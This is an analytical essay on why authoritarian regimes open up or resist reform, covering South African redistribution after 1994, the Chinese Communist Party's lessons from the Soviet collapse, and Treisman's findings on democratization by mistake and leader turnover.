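The poor gained after the ANC took power, as expected if citizens wanted the vote to secure redistribution, but much of the gain came late. *Racial Inequality and Redistribution in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (Czajka and Gethin, 2025) combines surveys, tax records, national accounts and budgets for 1993 to 2019. Until 2005, inequality before tax rose, racial gaps widened and redistribution stagnated. Inequality before tax then fell back towards its 1993 level, while more progressive taxes and benefits sharply reduced inequality after tax. The ratio of white to black incomes before tax halved over the period, partly because the highest black incomes grew quickly. About a fifth of the tax burden moved from whites to high-earning black people. The racial gap in 2019 was the smallest ever recorded, but still extreme by international standards.

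Household spending followed a similar course in later years. According to Makgetla (2025), in *Closing inequality gaps by class stalls though improves by race*, white households made up 13 per cent of all households and 45 per cent of spending in 2005, but 9 per cent of households and 25 per cent of spending by 2022. These shares imply that the average white household spent almost seven times as much as the average African household in 2005 and almost four times as much in 2022. But progress towards equality across the whole population stalled in the decade before 2022.

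In 2023 white-headed households still had an average income of R676,375, compared with R143,632 for black African-headed households, according to Statistics South Africa's *Income & Expenditure Survey (IES) 2022/2023*. The share of people below a poverty line of R1,300 a month nevertheless fell by 19.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2023, to 37.9 per cent, according to the agency's *Poverty Trends in South Africa* (2025).

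Power-sharing cannot explain the slow start to redistribution, which stagnated until 2005 even though the NP left the cabinet in 1996. *Understanding the Democratic Transition in South Africa* (Inman and Rubinfeld 2012) attributes the restraint to federalism. In its model, the national majority sets tax rates, but provinces run by the elite control services that the poor need, so each side can hurt the other. But the NP won only one of the nine provinces in 1994, while the ANC won seven.

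Another explanation is that the rich could move their money abroad. *Political transition in a small open economy* (2014) argues that this threat made democracy more acceptable to the elite, because a future government would have to limit taxes to keep capital in the country. The growth of the financial sector late in the apartheid period made the threat more credible. The threat would have continued to restrain the ANC after the coalition ended, so it fits the timing better than the NP's cabinet seats do. If this explanation is right, some of the protection white South Africans had after 1994 did not depend on what de Klerk negotiated.

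## China: a ruling party that studied the Soviet collapse and refused political reform

In the 1980s China's Communist leaders planned to take their party out of the day-to-day running of the government. They dropped most of the plan after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. When the Soviet party fell two years later, they had researchers study why. The conclusions that China's leaders have come to emphasize have hardened their refusal to reform the political system.

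### The reform that Deng asked for

Deng Xiaoping, China's dominant leader from 1978, argued for changing how the party and state were led at a Politburo meeting in August 1980. *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership* (Deng, 1980) listed the main problems as bureaucracy, over-concentration of power, patriarchal methods, life tenure and privilege. Party committees had taken over decisions that belonged to ministries and enterprises, and the first secretary often made those decisions alone. Deng wanted to separate the party's responsibilities from the government's and to replace ageing officials with younger, better-trained ones. Zhao Ziyang became premier in the first round of changes.

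Deng did not intend to let voters remove the party. He judged institutions by whether they helped China modernize, and expected the new officials to uphold party leadership. Country Studies' *The Third Wave of Reform, Beginning in 1986* notes that he also called for stronger people's congresses and an independent judiciary, but by 1986 China's leaders mainly wanted to stop party officials from interfering in government and the economy. That September, Deng (1986) told the Polish leader Wojciech Jaruzelski that both countries had copied the Soviet political model, which did not seem very successful even in the Soviet Union.

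Deng asked Zhao for his ideas on political reform the same year. Zhao's former secretary, Bao Tong, became director of the Central Committee's Office of Political Reform (Project Syndicate, *Bao Tong*). Bao (2005) recalls in *Remembering Zhao Ziyang* that Deng saw reform as a way to make the system more effective. Zhao was more enthusiastic. When he became general secretary in 1987, a foreign journalist asked what he would do, and he answered, "Reforms. Reform of the political system!"

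In his report to the Thirteenth Party Congress that October, Zhao proposed that the party stop administering government affairs directly. Yan Jiaqi, an adviser who apparently helped draft the report, explained the idea in the *People's Daily*. Under the plan, the party would set policy and choose leading officials but abolish the party groups that supervised each ministry from within. The congress also gave delegates slightly more candidates than seats for the Central Committee, and a leading conservative, Deng Liqun, failed to win a place.

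Zhao may have wanted to go further. ChinaFile's *Zhao Ziyang's Legacy* reconstructs what he might have done, and describes a model probably close to Singapore's, with freer media, some tolerance of dissent, stronger congresses and an army that answered to the state. He did draw on China's neighbours for economic policy. *Politics Reform at the Crossroad* (Nathan 2023) explains that he based his plan for export industries along the coast on Taiwan and the other fast-growing Asian economies. The idea came from a few young economists, including the 33-year-old Wang Jian, and Zhao needed Deng's authority to carry it out, as he did for his political reforms.

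Zhao's programme would have liberalized China without democratizing it. He endorsed parliamentary democracy only later, in memoirs that he recorded secretly under house arrest.

### What the party dropped after June 1989

Zhao opposed using martial law against the protesters. He lost his post and spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Bao went to prison for seven years. Ajioka writes that the reformists lost power and that much of their agenda was suspended. The party closed Bao's office and restored the party groups in the ministries, so the separation of party and government largely ended before it had taken effect.

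The reforms that survived did not threaten the party's control. Officials still had to retire, and villagers kept electing committees to run local affairs. According to the China Media Project, many people took the smooth handovers to Hu Jintao in 2002 and Xi Jinping in 2012 as proof that the limits Deng had wanted on personal power were becoming real.

### What Chinese researchers concluded about the Soviet Union

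The best-known account of the party's research comes from the American political scientist David Shambaugh, who read its internal studies for a 2008 book. In a talk transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *China's Communist Party* (2008), he said that the collapse of the other communist parties, especially the execution of Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu, had shaken China's leaders, who then ordered a long series of assessments. The Diplomat's *The CCP’s Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union’s Collapse* (2022) dates the main study to 1993–2004 and names Zeng Qinghong, an ally of President Jiang Zemin, as its sponsor.

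The American Interest's *How China Is Ruled* (2008) points out that the leaders keep most of their discussions secret, so scholars have to infer them from speeches, articles and commissioned studies. The number of lessons reported also varies. The Diplomat says Shambaugh's book lists 44, while Shambaugh told his Brookings audience that it had a table of more than 60 causes.

Shambaugh found that Western specialists generally blamed Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse, while Chinese analysts traced it back to Stalin's personality cult and what they called his totalitarian control. They praised Nikita Khrushchev, whom Mao had denounced, as the first great communist reformer, and suggested that the Soviet Union could have reformed from the late 1950s if Leonid Brezhnev had not overthrown him. Stagnation followed under an ageing leadership, with a closed economy, a hollow ideology and local party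 branches that had stopped working. On this reading, the Soviet party fell because it was too rigid.

The party's Central Committee adopted its official conclusions at a plenum in September 2004. Shambaugh described several reforms that he thought followed from the research:

- The party recruited entrepreneurs and professionals, and tried to remove incompetent members.
- Officials had to attend regular courses at some 2,800 party schools, where at most a tenth of the teaching was ideological and the rest covered skills such as budgeting and auditing.
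- Disciplinary bodies punished about 110,000 officials a year and expelled about 25,000 from the party.
- The public could comment on proposed appointments, and about 80 per cent of village governments held elections with more than one candidate.

Shambaugh even thought that the eight minor parties, which accept Communist leadership, might be able to compete in elections in about twenty years. That would have gone beyond anything the leaders had promised, and they were trying to make one-party rule work better. *The Adaptability of the Chinese Communist Party* lists four threats that the party identified from the events of 1989: political pluralism, economic stagnation, social discontent and ideological subversion.

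### From rigidity to betrayal

A second explanation, present from the beginning, held that the Soviet leaders had surrendered their ideology and then lost control of the army. Jiang said in December 1991 that the Soviet bloc had fallen because it abandoned the socialist path. The journalist Gao Yu (2013) reports in *Beijing Observation* that Hu denounced Gorbachev as a traitor to socialism on 19 September 2004, when he became head of the military. The plenum ended that day, so the leadership approved reforms based on the first explanation while its leader was promoting the second.

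The party shifted its emphasis between two films about the collapse that it made for its own officials. Sine's *Learning from the Soviet Collapse* compares the first, an eight-part documentary from 2006, with the second, a 94-minute one from 2022. Both defended Stalin, blamed Western subversion and accused Gorbachev of betrayal. But the 2006 film also spent much time on a privileged class of officials who had plundered the Soviet Union until its people abandoned the party. The 2022 film left out privilege and corruption. Khrushchev, the hero of the studies that Shambaugh read, had become a villain for attacking Stalin's record in 1956.

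Sine doubts that the leaders changed their minds about the causes of the Soviet collapse. Li Shenming was the lead author of both films, and Sine suggests that the party changed only what it wanted junior officials to hear. By 2022 Xi had also spent a decade fighting corruption, so a film about corrupt communists was perhaps less useful to him. Sine's doubts are a fair reason not to draw too sharp a line between Hu and Xi. Still, researchers in the 1990s had used the Soviet case to argue for changes in how the party worked, while officials who watched the 2022 film learned mainly to be loyal and keep control of history.

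Shambaugh praised the party's reforms in 2008 but later came to see it as slowly ossifying, according to The American Interest's *China's Uncertain Future* (2015). The party's own researchers had found the same fault in the Soviet party.

### Xi's remarks, leaked and published

Xi became general secretary in November 2012 and toured the southern province of Guangdong the next month. State media presented him as a reformer in Deng's tradition. In January Gao published extracts from Xi's private remarks to officials. Xi said the Soviet party had collapsed because its ideals and beliefs had been shaken. He also said the army had been separated from the party, so the men who detained Gorbachev in August 1991 had no instruments of power. Although the Soviet party had proportionally more members than China's, he said, "nobody was man enough to stand up and resist."

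The party did not publish these remarks. Buckley (2013), in *Vows of Change in China Belie Private Warning*, reported that three insiders who had seen copies confirmed them on condition of anonymity. Official publications have since supported the leaked account. In a speech of 5 January 2013, published in English as *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (Xi 2024), Xi blamed the collapse on the total rejection of Soviet history, including Lenin and Stalin, after which party organizations stopped functioning and the troops stopped obeying. The line about manhood is missing from that text, but Xi repeated it in a 2018 speech, introducing it with the words "I have said". He added that the Soviet party had taken power with 200,000 members and lost it with nearly 20 million. The party journal *Qiushi* printed the 2018 speech in October 2019, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University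 (2019) reproduced it.

In the published speech of January 2013, Xi also told the Central Committee that without the economic reforms of 1978, China would have faced crises like those of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. He therefore drew the lesson that a party must reform the economy while protecting its own authority and history.

In April 2013 the party's General Office circulated a notice on ideology that became known as Document No. 9. It warned officials against seven trends. China Digital Times' *ChinaFile Translation of the CCP's "Document 9"* (2013) lists Western constitutional democracy, universal values, the Western idea of journalism and civil society among them. The other three were neoliberal economics, historical nihilism and doubts about whether China was still socialist.

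This document was also leaked. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) explains that a Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained the text. ChinaFile's editors were confident it was authentic but unsure whether it represented the whole leadership or one faction. Boehler reports in *Party's attempt to crack whip comes under fire* that Yang Tianshi, a government adviser, publicly criticized the document's authors for treating legitimate demands for reform as the work of hostile forces. The strongest evidence that the document is genuine came from the government's prosecution of Gao. The police detained her in 2014, and state television showed her confessing to leaking a highly confidential document. Her lawyer all but acknowledged that it was Document No. 9, according to the Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts*. A court sentenced her to seven years in prison in 2015.

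### The campaign over history and the end of term limits

The party's campaign against "historical nihilism", its name for accounts of the past that undermine its right to rule, drew directly on the Soviet case. *Lessons from the Collapse of Soviet Communism* (Ji 2017), by a senior official in the party's translation office, attributed the collapse to the ruling elite's rejection of its own heritage. In 2021 China amended its criminal law to punish slander of heroes and martyrs with up to three years in prison, and the internet regulator opened a hotline for reporting nihilist comments.

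On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress voted by 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions, to remove the president's two-term limit. Officials said this brought the presidency into line with Xi's more powerful posts as party leader and military chairman, which had no formal term limits. The change allowed Xi to stay in power, as Wang observes in *Xi Jinping's speech shows China's Communist Party is still haunted*. It also weakened one of the main reforms that had grown out of Deng's 1980 speech. Chinese researchers had listed old leaders who would not retire among the causes of the Soviet collapse, and the party had introduced regular retirement partly in response.

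Xi began a third term as general secretary in October 2022. The next party congress is due in 2027, when he will be 74, a year younger than Brezhnev was when he died in office. In earlier successions, the future leader joined the Politburo's Standing Committee years in advance, Hu ten years before he took over and Xi five. Xi also spent two years as a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, before becoming leader. The Standing Committee chosen in 2022 included nobody young enough to fit this pattern. In October 2025 a vacant vice-chairmanship of the commission went to a general, Zhang Shengmin, rather than to a civilian who might succeed Xi. If Xi followed the old pattern, he would bring a successor onto the Standing Committee in 2027 and hand over in 2032. But no rule requires a long apprenticeship, so he could also retire or name a successor suddenly.

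### Is the Soviet lesson sound?

The general claim that political reform destroyed the Soviet party's power is well supported, since the party could probably have lasted through the 1990s without reform. Xi's more specific explanations are weaker. Glasnost opened the party's past to criticism, but Politburo members blamed their losses in the 1989 election on shortages as well as hostile newspapers.

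Xi's point about separating the army from the party fits the coup of August 1991 poorly. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, was one of the plotters, so they had instruments of power. They were unwilling to use them fully, and Xi's complaint that nobody was man enough comes closer to what happened.

Taiwan is the obvious counterexample to the Soviet lesson, because the Kuomintang is still one of the island's two main parties. Deng probably knew about Taiwan's reforms. A memoir on the Nippon Foundation's website quotes the journalist Willy Lam, who wrote that Deng and Chiang Ching-kuo had briefly studied together in Moscow and that Deng greatly admired Chiang's statecraft until Chiang began political reform. Whether Taiwan refutes the Soviet lesson depends on what the Chinese leaders want to preserve. The Kuomintang survived as a party, but it lost the presidency in 2000. For leaders who want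 never to lose power, Taiwan is also a warning, though a milder one than the Soviet Union.

If they would accept the risk of losing elections, the question is which of the two cases China resembles.

| | Taiwan before reform | Soviet Union before reform | China now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic record | Decades of rapid growth | Stagnation | Decades of rapid growth, now slower |
| Experience of contested elections | Local elections for decades, some national seats from 1969 | None | Mostly in villages |
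| Known support for the party | About 70 per cent of the vote | Unknown | Unknown |
| National divisions | Mainlanders ruled a Taiwanese majority | Fifteen republics with their own governments | More than nine-tenths Han Chinese, with unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang |

China's economy looks more like Taiwan's than the Soviet Union's, and the country is less likely to break up than the Soviet Union was. But its leaders know as little about how much support they have as Gorbachev's colleagues did.

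### The case for and against a concession from strength

Slater and Wong think the Chinese party could be more likely to concede democratic reform when its strength is growing than when it is extremely weak. They say most scholars had hoped reform would come from an economic crash or an irreparable split in the party. China has the growth record, the capable state and the moderate middle class that helped ruling parties elsewhere in Asia win free elections. Its state would probably keep functioning if the party lost an election.

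However, conceding to thrive requires a party to know roughly how popular it is, and Slater and Wong argue that this is especially difficult in China. China has no national elections in which an opposition can compete, not even unfair ones like those Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia held. The party therefore cannot easily tell when it has passed its peak, and has less reason to be confident of winning a free vote.

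The party cannot reliably learn how people would vote from surveys, protests or village elections. People who fear punishment may hide their opinions in surveys. Most protests concern local grievances such as unpaid wages or seized land, so they are weak evidence of support for the party or opposition to it. Village elections measure the popularity of individual candidates more than that of the party, and since 2018 the party has encouraged its village secretaries to hold the elected post themselves.

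The party could first hold contested elections for county or city governments and learn from the results. But the public would see the results too, as Soviet voters did in 1989, and the party might then find it hard to go back. It would run this risk at any level of government important enough for the results to be useful. A strong party could more easily withstand a bad result, which supports Slater and Wong's advice to move early, but a party that believes it is strong sees little need to test its support.

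When Chiang Ching-kuo tolerated an opposition party, the Kuomintang could judge its electoral chances largely because it had already held limited national elections for seventeen years. If China's leaders began holding such elections now, they would probably need a similarly long time before they could judge their own chances as well.

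## How often rulers miscalculated, and whether better forecasts would have stopped reform

China's leaders regard Gorbachev's reforms as a blunder. If most rulers who opened their regimes blundered too, better information might have kept many dictatorships in place. The political scientist Daniel Treisman has made the fullest attempt to count such errors. In *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020), he examined 270 episodes of democratization since 1800 and concluded that about three-quarters followed a mistake by the incumbents.

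### What counts as a mistake

Treisman defines a mistake as an action, or a failure to act, with a lower expected payoff than an available alternative. The expected payoff depends on the true odds, whatever the ruler believed. A ruler can therefore err by reasoning well from false information or badly from accurate information. In a later essay for Asterisk, Treisman supposes that one action has a 20 per cent chance of saving a regime and another has 10 per cent. Choosing the second will generally be a mistake, even though the regime would probably fall either way. He does not count it as a mistake when rulers knowingly give up power to avoid bloodshed, or allow free elections because they expect to win them.

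He put each episode into one of three categories. Democratization was deliberate if the leader announced reforms before losing power and made no clear mistake. It was unavoidable if the leader lost power before any reform and had made no clear mistake. It happened by mistake if at least one error probably contributed to it, even if the ruler's final decision to step down was sensible by the time he made it.

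Scholars disagree about what democratization is, so Treisman used eight definitions. Two require a country's democracy score to rise by a large amount within three years, on either V-Dem's index or the 21-point scale of the Polity dataset. Three require the country to cross a threshold, such as holding competitive elections in which at least half of men can vote. The other three combine a large rise with a threshold. The definitions produced 316 cases in total, but he dropped 46 because he could find no democratic reform behind the change in the data. The *Online Appendix to “Democracy by mistake”* (Treisman 2020) gives the example of Venezuela, whose Polity score rose after Hugo Chávez died in 2013, apparently because his successor had less charisma.

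For each remaining episode, Treisman wrote a summary from histories, memoirs, newspapers and diplomatic cables, using more than 2,000 sources in all. He looked for ten types of mistake, rated his confidence in each on a five-point scale, and counted only those he thought "probably" or "very probably" contributed. He also had to name the better option the ruler had passed up.

### What the count found

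On average across the eight definitions, 74 per cent of democratizations followed a mistake, 23 per cent were deliberate and 3 per cent were unavoidable. The share that followed a mistake ranged from 67 to 85 per cent, depending on the definition. It rose from 59 per cent in the period up to 1926 to 79 per cent from 1963 onwards.

| Mistake | Share of democratizations it contributed to |
|---|---|
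| Alienating the army or security services | 19–30% |
| Using violence that strengthened the opposition | 16–29% |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 19–27% |
| Failing badly in foreign policy, often in a war | 14–25% |
| Failing badly in domestic policy | 15–23% |
| Splitting the regime's civilian supporters | 12–22% |
| Refusing concessions that could have calmed or divided opponents | 9–15% |
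| Repressing or watching opponents too little | 10–15% |
| Making concessions that strengthened opponents (the slippery slope) | 8–12% |
| Choosing a covert democrat, or a leader too weak to defend the regime | 7–12% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because incumbents made two or more mistakes in half of the cases.

Most of these incumbents were not reformers. Under some definitions, nearly half of the episodes began when the old rulers were removed by force, and their successors introduced democracy. Argentina's generals, for example, lost power because they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Britain defeated them. The two mistakes most typical of regimes that liberalize themselves, the slippery slope and the covert democrat, each contributed to only about a tenth of cases. The 74 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how often reformers misjudged what they were doing.

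Treisman also tested five theories in which rulers choose democracy in their own interest. On average, 29 per cent of cases fitted at least one of them, including some in which the rulers had already made a mistake. Popular unrest preceded at least three-quarters of democratizations, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of revolutionary threat would predict, but only 4 to 6 per cent fitted the rest of their argument. In many of the others, protesters overthrew the ruler before he could offer them anything, or were angry about a lost war or a stolen election rather than demanding redistribution.

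### How the famous cases fit

| Case | Classification | Who made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Slippery slope; also a covert democrat | Gorbachev, and the colleagues who chose him |
| Chile | Mishandled referendum | Pinochet |
| Spain | Covert democrats, who then negotiated democracy deliberately | Franco |
| Taiwan under Lee Teng-hui | Covert democrat | The Kuomintang |
| Indonesia | Covert democrat | Suharto, who picked Habibie |
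| South Africa | Deliberate choice | Nobody |

Treisman classes Spain as a case of democratization by mistake, although Suárez and Fernández-Miranda understood very well what their reform law would do. The mistake was Franco's, and he died before the reforms began. He had trusted Juan Carlos and had let Suárez rise even after noticing his "dangerous" ambition. Leaving out errors in which the leader himself took no part, such as a party's choice of the wrong successor, changes the overall figures little. Franco's error would still count, because he was the leader when he made it.

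South Africa is Treisman's clearest example of an elite that gave people the vote to prevent a revolution. He dates the episode to 1994, by which time fear of wider violence was strong. That explanation works less well for 1990, when de Klerk legalized the ANC. When a process lasts years, how a historian classifies it depends heavily on which decision they have in mind.

According to the appendix, two of the best-known openings, Gorbachev's reforms of 1988–90 and Chiang Ching-kuo's of 1986–87, qualify for the list under only one of the eight definitions, a large rise in the Polity score. Taiwan's 1992 opening, under Lee, meets all eight. Treisman looked separately at openings that raised a country's score without making it a democracy, and found a mistake in 61 to 63 per cent of them.

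### A softliner's choice in numbers

Treisman builds on a 1991 model by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, in which two false assumptions can lead a regime into democracy. Hardliners may believe that their softliner colleagues want to preserve the regime when the softliners actually prefer full democracy. Or softliners may open the regime because they believe they can stop halfway by threatening repression.

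In the second situation, the softliner first decides whether to open the regime a little. If he does, society can accept the new limits, for instance by joining approved parties and unions, or keep organizing. If it keeps organizing, he has to crack down or let the country become a democracy. The following numbers are invented to illustrate his choice.

| Outcome | Value to the softliner |
|---|---|
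| A limited opening that society accepts | 10 |
| The status quo | 8 |
| Full transition to democracy | 5 |
| A crackdown | 3 |

If society refuses to stop, he will allow the transition, because 5 is better than 3. Before opening, he therefore has to compare a guaranteed 8 with a gamble between 10 and 5. If the probability that society accepts is *p*, opening is worth 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*). He should open only if this is more than 8, which requires *p* to be above 0.6.

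Suppose he believes the chance is 80 per cent. Opening then seems worth 9, and he goes ahead. If the true chance is only 20 per cent, opening is worth 6, and he has made a mistake by Treisman's definition even though his arithmetic was right. He may have got the odds wrong because he assumed people would fear a crackdown, when anyone who knows his preferences can see that he would rather give way than order one.

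If the true chance is 70 per cent, opening is worth 8.5 and is the right decision. Three times in ten it will still lead to a transition the ruler did not want, but that does not make the decision a mistake.

A different leader might value full transition at 9. Even the worst outcome he can expect from opening is then better than the status quo, so he opens whatever the odds. Hardliners who think he values transition at 5 will assume he expects to stay in control, and will make the other mistake Przeworski described.

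The value of the status quo also matters. If the first softliner expects the regime to decay until the status quo is worth only 6, opening is the better choice once the chance of acceptance passes 20 per cent. De Klerk reasoned similarly in 1990 that the National Party would never again be in such a strong position to negotiate.

### How far to trust the count

A research assistant recoded 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources without seeing Treisman's results. The assistant and Treisman each attributed 12 of the 14 to mistakes, but they agreed less about what the mistakes were. The figures in the appendix imply that the assistant found a major failure of domestic policy in seven cases and Treisman in two. The assistant also saw a slippery slope in two cases where Treisman did not. Treisman takes the extra mistakes as a sign that his own coding was cautious, but they may equally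 mean that the categories are loose enough for a determined reader to find an error in most histories. Any one of ten types of mistake is enough to put a case in the largest category, so each case has many chances to end up there.

The count also leaves out every regime that survived. Dictators who stayed in power may have alienated their officers or rigged elections clumsily just as often. Without those cases, nobody can tell how much a given mistake raises the chance of democracy. Treisman accepts this and makes no general causal claim. The omission is especially serious for the slippery slope. Most of the openings that V-Dem researchers counted ended without democracy, and some of those rulers presumably made concessions that worked as they had hoped. If such concessions usually work, a ruler who tried them and fell may have made a reasonable bet.

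Knowing that a regime fell can also make its last decisions look worse than they were. Treisman replies in Asterisk that hindsight bias makes past events seem inevitable, which should lead historians to overlook avoidable errors. He has a point about regimes that historians regard as doomed, but his reply does not address how people also tend to judge a decision by its result. If South Korea's two main opposition leaders had united in 1987, Roh Tae-woo would probably have lost, and his offer of direct elections would be easy to call a blunder, even though the offer itself would have been the same.

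Treisman agrees that a lost gamble need not be a mistake. To tell the two apart, he looks for rulers who quickly reversed a policy, ignored warnings from colleagues or later admitted an error. He also rejects about 7 per cent of possible mistakes because avoiding them would have required too many other changes to history. One of the easy cases is from December 1989, when Romanian state television broadcast a rally live and the country watched the crowd boo Nicolae Ceaușescu days before he fell. He could have delayed the broadcast until the rally was over.

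Admissions of error are harder to interpret. Treisman notes that Gorbachev listed five mistakes when asked in a 2011 interview. Asterisk cites the same interview, whose headline was that he should have abandoned the Communist Party earlier. That is not an admission that he failed to preserve the party's rule, because by 2011 he was judging himself by a different aim, and perhaps with his reputation in mind.

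Some political scientists objected more broadly that anyone can explain a puzzling action by calling it irrational. Treisman answers that this is harder than it sounds, since a historian must work out what the rational choice was and then find evidence of what the ruler was thinking. He also points out that many rulers made several errors, so he could be wrong about some of the errors without changing the overall result. This protects the result against random misjudgements on his part, but not if hindsight led him to overstate the rulers' errors in every case.

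He is probably right that rulers often lost power through avoidable errors, because many of his examples do not depend on fine judgements about odds. The exact figure of 74 per cent is less certain, and it cannot be applied to reformers.

### What accurate forecasts would have changed

Treisman defines mistakes broadly enough to include errors that a ruler could not have avoided with the information he had. This is useful here because those are the errors that better forecasts would correct.

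Accurate forecasts would have stopped some openings. According to Treisman, Gorbachev's memoirs show that he wanted a humane socialism led by a revived Communist Party within unchanged borders. If he had known in 1987 that contested elections would help end both the party's rule and the Soviet state, he would have had strong reasons to choose another course. His later regrets suggest he might have reformed differently rather than left the old system alone. With the same foresight, his colleagues would almost certainly have chosen someone else in 1985. One of them, Vitaly Vorotnikov, wrote that they had believed in Gorbachev for a very long time and understood what was happening "far too late".

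Pinochet could not easily have cancelled the 1988 plebiscite, because his own constitution required it, but his regime had more choice about how to run it. His advisers had seen a fraudulent election disgrace Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986, and they thought the best way to avoid the same disgrace was to make fraud impossible. That advice made sense only if they expected to win. If they had had a reliable forecast of defeat, the commanders would have had a reason to nominate a more popular candidate, and Pinochet would have had a stronger reason to cheat.

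Better forecasts would have prompted other openings. Suppose the softliner in the example thinks society has an even chance of accepting a limited opening. Opening then has an expected value of 7.5, which is less than the value of keeping the regime closed, so he doesn't open. If he knew beforehand how society would respond, he would open when it was going to accept and stay closed otherwise. Perfect forecasts would give this ruler more reason to liberalize, but his reforms would never lead to democracy.

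A ruling party that could concede and thrive may have no reliable way to know that it would win. In South Korea in 1987, an accurate forecast that the opposition would split its vote would have made Roh's concession look much safer. Malaysia's UMNO might have been more willing to reform in 1998 if its leaders had known how badly they would lose twenty years later. But the same forecast would also have shown that they could refuse and still govern for those twenty years, so it might have changed nothing.

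Better forecasts would not have stopped rulers who wanted democracy, or at least did not fear it. According to Treisman, Juan Carlos wanted above all to preserve the monarchy and thought it needed modern political institutions. A forecast that Franco's system would disappear and the crown would survive would have encouraged him, but it would have led Franco to choose another heir. When insiders appoint a covert democrat, better information stops reform only if it reaches them before the appointment.

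Accurate forecasts would also have prevented rulers from conceding too little. The best example is the French king Louis-Philippe in 1848. As riots spread through Paris, Adolphe Thiers, whom he had asked to form a new government, begged him to extend the vote from about 0.5 per cent of the population to 0.8 per cent. Even the opposition was asking for only 1 per cent, according to Asterisk. The king refused because he did not want to lose his majority in parliament. He had to flee to England in disguise, and the provisional government that replaced him let almost all men vote in the next election. If he had foreseen this, he would probably have accepted Thiers's proposal, and France might have waited longer for near-universal male suffrage.

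In Treisman's count, refusals of this kind contributed to 9 to 15 per cent of democratizations, and excessive concessions to 8 to 12 per cent. Rulers with perfect foresight would therefore have had reason to concede more about as often as to concede less. Either way, they would have been trying to keep power, so accurate forecasts would probably have produced more limited liberalization and fewer transitions to democracy.

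Such forecasts were hard to obtain. Polls are unreliable where people fear the government, and apparent support can collapse quickly once people begin to defect. Before Nicaragua's 1990 election, a series of polls gave President Daniel Ortega a large lead, and he was writing his acceptance speech when voting ended, but he lost. Treisman cites work by Gretchen Casper and Michelle Taylor in which rulers and their opponents learn what the public thinks only from protests and election results. If so, a ruler may have to start liberalizing to find out whether it is safe, as the Soviet leaders did in 1989.

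Rulers also ignored good information when they had it. An earlier version of the study, *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2017), links the errors to overconfidence and the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events. In Mali in 1991, ministers warned President Moussa Traoré of unrest weeks before he lost power. He told them they were "panicking for nothing" and refused to make even promises he could later have withdrawn.

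## Why reform so often begins with a new leader

Traoré had ruled Mali for more than twenty years when he dismissed his ministers' warnings. Most of the rulers who opened their regimes had held power for much less time.

| Leader | Took power | Early step towards an opening | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernesto Geisel, Brazil | March 1974 | Allowed a fairly free election campaign, November 1974 | 8 months |
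| Juan Carlos, Spain | November 1975 | Appointed Suárez, July 1976 | 7 months |
| Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet Union | March 1985 | Proposed contested elections, January 1987 | 22 months |
| F. W. de Klerk, South Africa | August 1989 | Legalized the ANC, February 1990 | Under 6 months |
| B. J. Habibie, Indonesia | May 1998 | Freed political prisoners and allowed new parties, 1998 | A few months |
| Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan | May 1978 | Tolerated the DPP, September 1986 | 8 years |

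Chiang is the main exception. He had run the government as premier for six years before he became president, and he was near death when he allowed an opposition party.

In Spain, the Soviet Union and South Africa, the new leader took over after the old one died or had a stroke. The pressures for reform did not create the vacancy, so the change of leader probably mattered in itself. Indonesia is less clear, because the crisis that drove out Suharto also pushed Habibie towards elections. But reform happened in all these cases, so they cannot show whether new leaders are generally more likely to reform than old ones.

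### Income matters after the ruler leaves

In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, Treisman (2015) studied autocracies between 1875 and 2004 and concluded that higher income leads to democracy mainly after the incumbent leader leaves. This would explain why rich countries are usually democracies even though some dictatorships, such as Franco's Spain, grew richer for decades without political change.

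He listed the 21 autocratic rulers under whom income per head rose above $6,000 in 1990 prices. On average, their countries lost 0.7 points on the 21-point Polity scale of democracy while they ruled, and gained 8.1 points in the decade after they left. The average gain for all non-democracies was 1.1 points. But these cases are not all independent. The Allies conquered Germany at the end of Hitler's rule, and the communist governments of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria all fell within a few months of each other.

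Treisman's statistical test used many more countries. He took countries below Polity's threshold for democracy and compared their scores at intervals of one to twenty years. Controlling for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends, he tested whether income had more effect on these scores when a leader had recently left office.

The ten-year comparison covers 119 countries. After a change of leader, a country ten times as rich as another would eventually score about 0.39 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 8 points on the original scale. If the leader stayed, the difference would be about 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern was clear over periods of five years or more, but not from one year to the next.

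Demands for democracy might themselves bring down a leader, so Treisman looked separately at 100 cases in which a ruler died naturally. In the decade after the death, countries with incomes of $10,000 per head gained 0.19 more on the 0-to-1 democracy scale than countries with $1,000. In decades without a change of leader, income made no difference. Recessions did not lead richer autocracies to liberalize unless the leader also fell. In a later review, Treisman (2020) calls leader change the most general of several triggers, which also include economic crises and military defeats.

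Treisman points out that Taiwan's opening came within ten years of the previous leader's exit. Chiang fits the pattern by that standard, but he had been president for eight years, so calling him a new leader is questionable.

The results imply that economic growth creates a dilemma for dictators, because it helps them stay in power but makes their regimes harder to pass on. So far, death has limited how long any dictator can rule, but much longer lives, or AI systems that kept enforcing a founder's wishes, could change that.

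### Why long-serving rulers rarely reform

Treisman's main explanation is selection. Rulers who reform tend to create a democracy or lose power in an election or a coup, and either way they stop being dictators. Those who remain after twenty years are mostly people who never wanted reform. On this view, Franco never wanted it either. Treisman found that rulers who went on to serve 17 years or more did not respond to higher national income with reform, even in their first year.

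Dictators who have held power for decades also differ from those who have just taken office. In their first year, 58 per cent of autocratic leaders had a university degree, compared with 36 per cent of those in their thirtieth year. Education seems to matter only in richer countries. At an income of $10,000 per head, graduates raised their country's score by 0.25 more than other rulers did, but at $1,000 there was no difference. Military rulers, who liberalize more than others, also leave office sooner.

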